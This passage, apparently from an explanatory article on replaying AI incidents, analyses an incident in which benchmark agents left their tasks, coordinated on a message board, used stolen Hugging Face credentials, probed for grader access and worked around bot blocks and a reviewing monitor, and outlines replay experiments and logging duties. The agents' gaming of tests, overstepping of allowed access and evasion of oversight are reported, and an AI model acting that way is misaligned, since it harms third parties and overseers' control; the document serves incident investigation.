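The investigators concluded that the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour because its impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Figures in OpenAI's technical report on the incident support this. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

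This is good evidence because each agent received its task before it misbehaved. But unsolved tasks may differ from solved ones in other ways. Agents also spend longer on them, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to work. The figures don't show what an agent with a solvable task would have done after finding the board.

The agents' stated reasons don't settle the matter either. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That gives two reasons, and the agent might have continued given only one of them.

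The agents' false belief about grading may also have been important. They could work out the flag within hours, but they thought a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. When a model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning about the grader or gaining access to it. If the agents had known that nobody would check, they might have submitted the flag and stopped.

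Replay could test that idea by changing what the agents read about grading. But the belief had at least two sources. The agents had read it in the ExploitGym paper, and they had also read in their instructions that they would fail if they used another approach. If either source was enough to sustain the belief, correcting only one would change nothing, as with the refund agent's two outdated records.

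A replay could also examine the effect of the message board, which reached the agents as a tool result. An investigator could proceed like this:

1. Choose a transcript and restore the agent's history to just before it first saw the messages.
2. In the control arm, return the recorded list of messages.
3. In the other arm, return an ordinary list of software packages, and keep the messages out of every later list as well.
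4. Stub everything that could reach a real system, and count how often the agent tries to break out of its task.

This is harder to replay than the refund case because other agents are involved. Recorded messages can stand in for those agents until the replayed agent asks something new, which the recording has no reply to. Investigators could simulate the replies or stop the replay at the agent's first decision after it sees the board. Stopping there avoids the need for new replies, but it shows only whether the agent tries to join in.

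Wijk and colleagues could not have run this experiment on the main model, an internal OpenAI model, because they had no access to it. The 122 GPT-5.6 Sol transcripts in the larger set would have been a more realistic starting point, since the researchers could query Sol. Results for Sol might not carry over to the internal model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

The investigation's agreed scope also left out some questions that call for a counterfactual, such as whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances and how the behaviour arose in training.

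### Experiments after the intrusion

OpenAI did run two experiments of its own, which resemble parts of a counterfactual replay.

In the first, OpenAI built a new evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. With the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's public products, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI tested this change on new runs and didn't continue any of the runs from July. It changed the harness and prompt together, so the result can't show which mattered. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives no model or sample size with the figure. It names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another.

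Even if the product settings had cut the number of attackers in July from 700 to 7, the attack would not necessarily have been 100 times smaller. Those seven agents might have achieved much less without the others' help. But a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others then used, so a few agents could still do serious harm. Measuring the settings' effect on the attack would require replaying a whole group of agents.

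In the second experiment, OpenAI gave recorded runs from the incident to its "auto-review" system, in which another model checks risky tool calls before they execute. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Chronicle tests repaired tools in much the same way, by sending a recorded request to new code.

The reviewer could flag an action without stopping the attack, because these agents rarely gave up. When Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots, they looked for ways around the block. To find out whether the reviewer would have stopped the attack, OpenAI would have to return the refusal to the agent as a tool result and let it continue. The agent might go back to its task, or it might try the same thing in a form that the reviewer doesn't recognise.

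### What prevents a replay

Most of the obstacles in this investigation could also arise in a much smaller one:

| What is missing | In the Hugging Face investigation | In an investigation of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model | OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model, and said its own researchers could not use it either | The provider has retired the model |
| The environment | OpenAI wiped compromised machines and began rebuilding the affected systems | The shop has updated its search index |
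| The log | Resets erased parts of many transcripts | The shop deleted its tool outputs before the customer complained |
| The reasoning | The investigators could read it all but publish only 30 excerpts word for word | The provider never gave the shop the model's reasoning |
| Private data | Hugging Face removed or disguised credentials and server names in its public timeline | The shop has deleted the customer's message to protect their privacy |
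| Access | OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions, and could redact non-public information | An outside expert cannot see the shop's systems |

Some of these obstacles follow from sensible decisions. A company that discovers intruders in its systems should remove them quickly, and it is reasonable to lock away a model that took part in an attack. But a company can deactivate a model without destroying the means to replay it. OpenAI kept the model's weights in restricted storage, so it could in principle run a controlled replay later if it also had a copy of the environment from before the clean-up. OpenAI had taken a useful step of this kind on 5 July, when it preserved the storage before replacing the system after an earlier compromise of the same repository.

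Agents can alter evidence before investigators preserve it. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained enough access to change it. Wijk and colleagues think significant changes are unlikely, but a copy made before then would have removed the doubt.

Missing reasoning matters because it may be part of the history the model saw. If the refund agent worked out at step 3 that the customer qualified for a full refund, and the provider fed that reasoning back to the model at step 4, the shop's log lacks some of the text that led to the payment. A replay from step 4 would then start from a different history. Branching at step 2 helps because the agent makes its later decisions again, but any reasoning from step 1 would still be missing.

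Removing private data can also change how the agent behaves, for example if it reads "[redacted]" where a password or an address used to be. Invented details in the same format are a better substitute, provided they are consistent, so that an order still belongs to the same invented customer in every tool result. The investigator should continue the run from both the original and the substituted text, without other edits, and check that the agent fails about as often in each. Someone with access to the original data has to run that comparison.

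An outside investigator without access to the data or the model can still ask the company to run the experiment, as the NTSB did with Uber. The investigator should choose the branch point, the change and the number of continuations in advance, and ask for the results of every run, including those in the control arm. Otherwise, the company could report only the replays that make its new safeguards look good.

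### Legal duties to keep logs and preserve the system

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring, to be able to record events automatically. An ordinary refund agent would probably not be classed as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not require the full text of every tool result, so a company could comply and still lack a record that it can replay.

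After a serious incident, the provider has to investigate. But under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, it must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Rolling the live system back to an earlier state, or testing a new prompt on it, could count as such an alteration.

Replaying on a copy should avoid this, as long as the original stays untouched. The safest order is to save the logs, the environment and the exact model version first, then make a second copy and experiment only on that. Any duties to protect personal data in the original system also apply to the copy, so it needs the same access controls.

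The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, so a company should check which dates now apply to its system.
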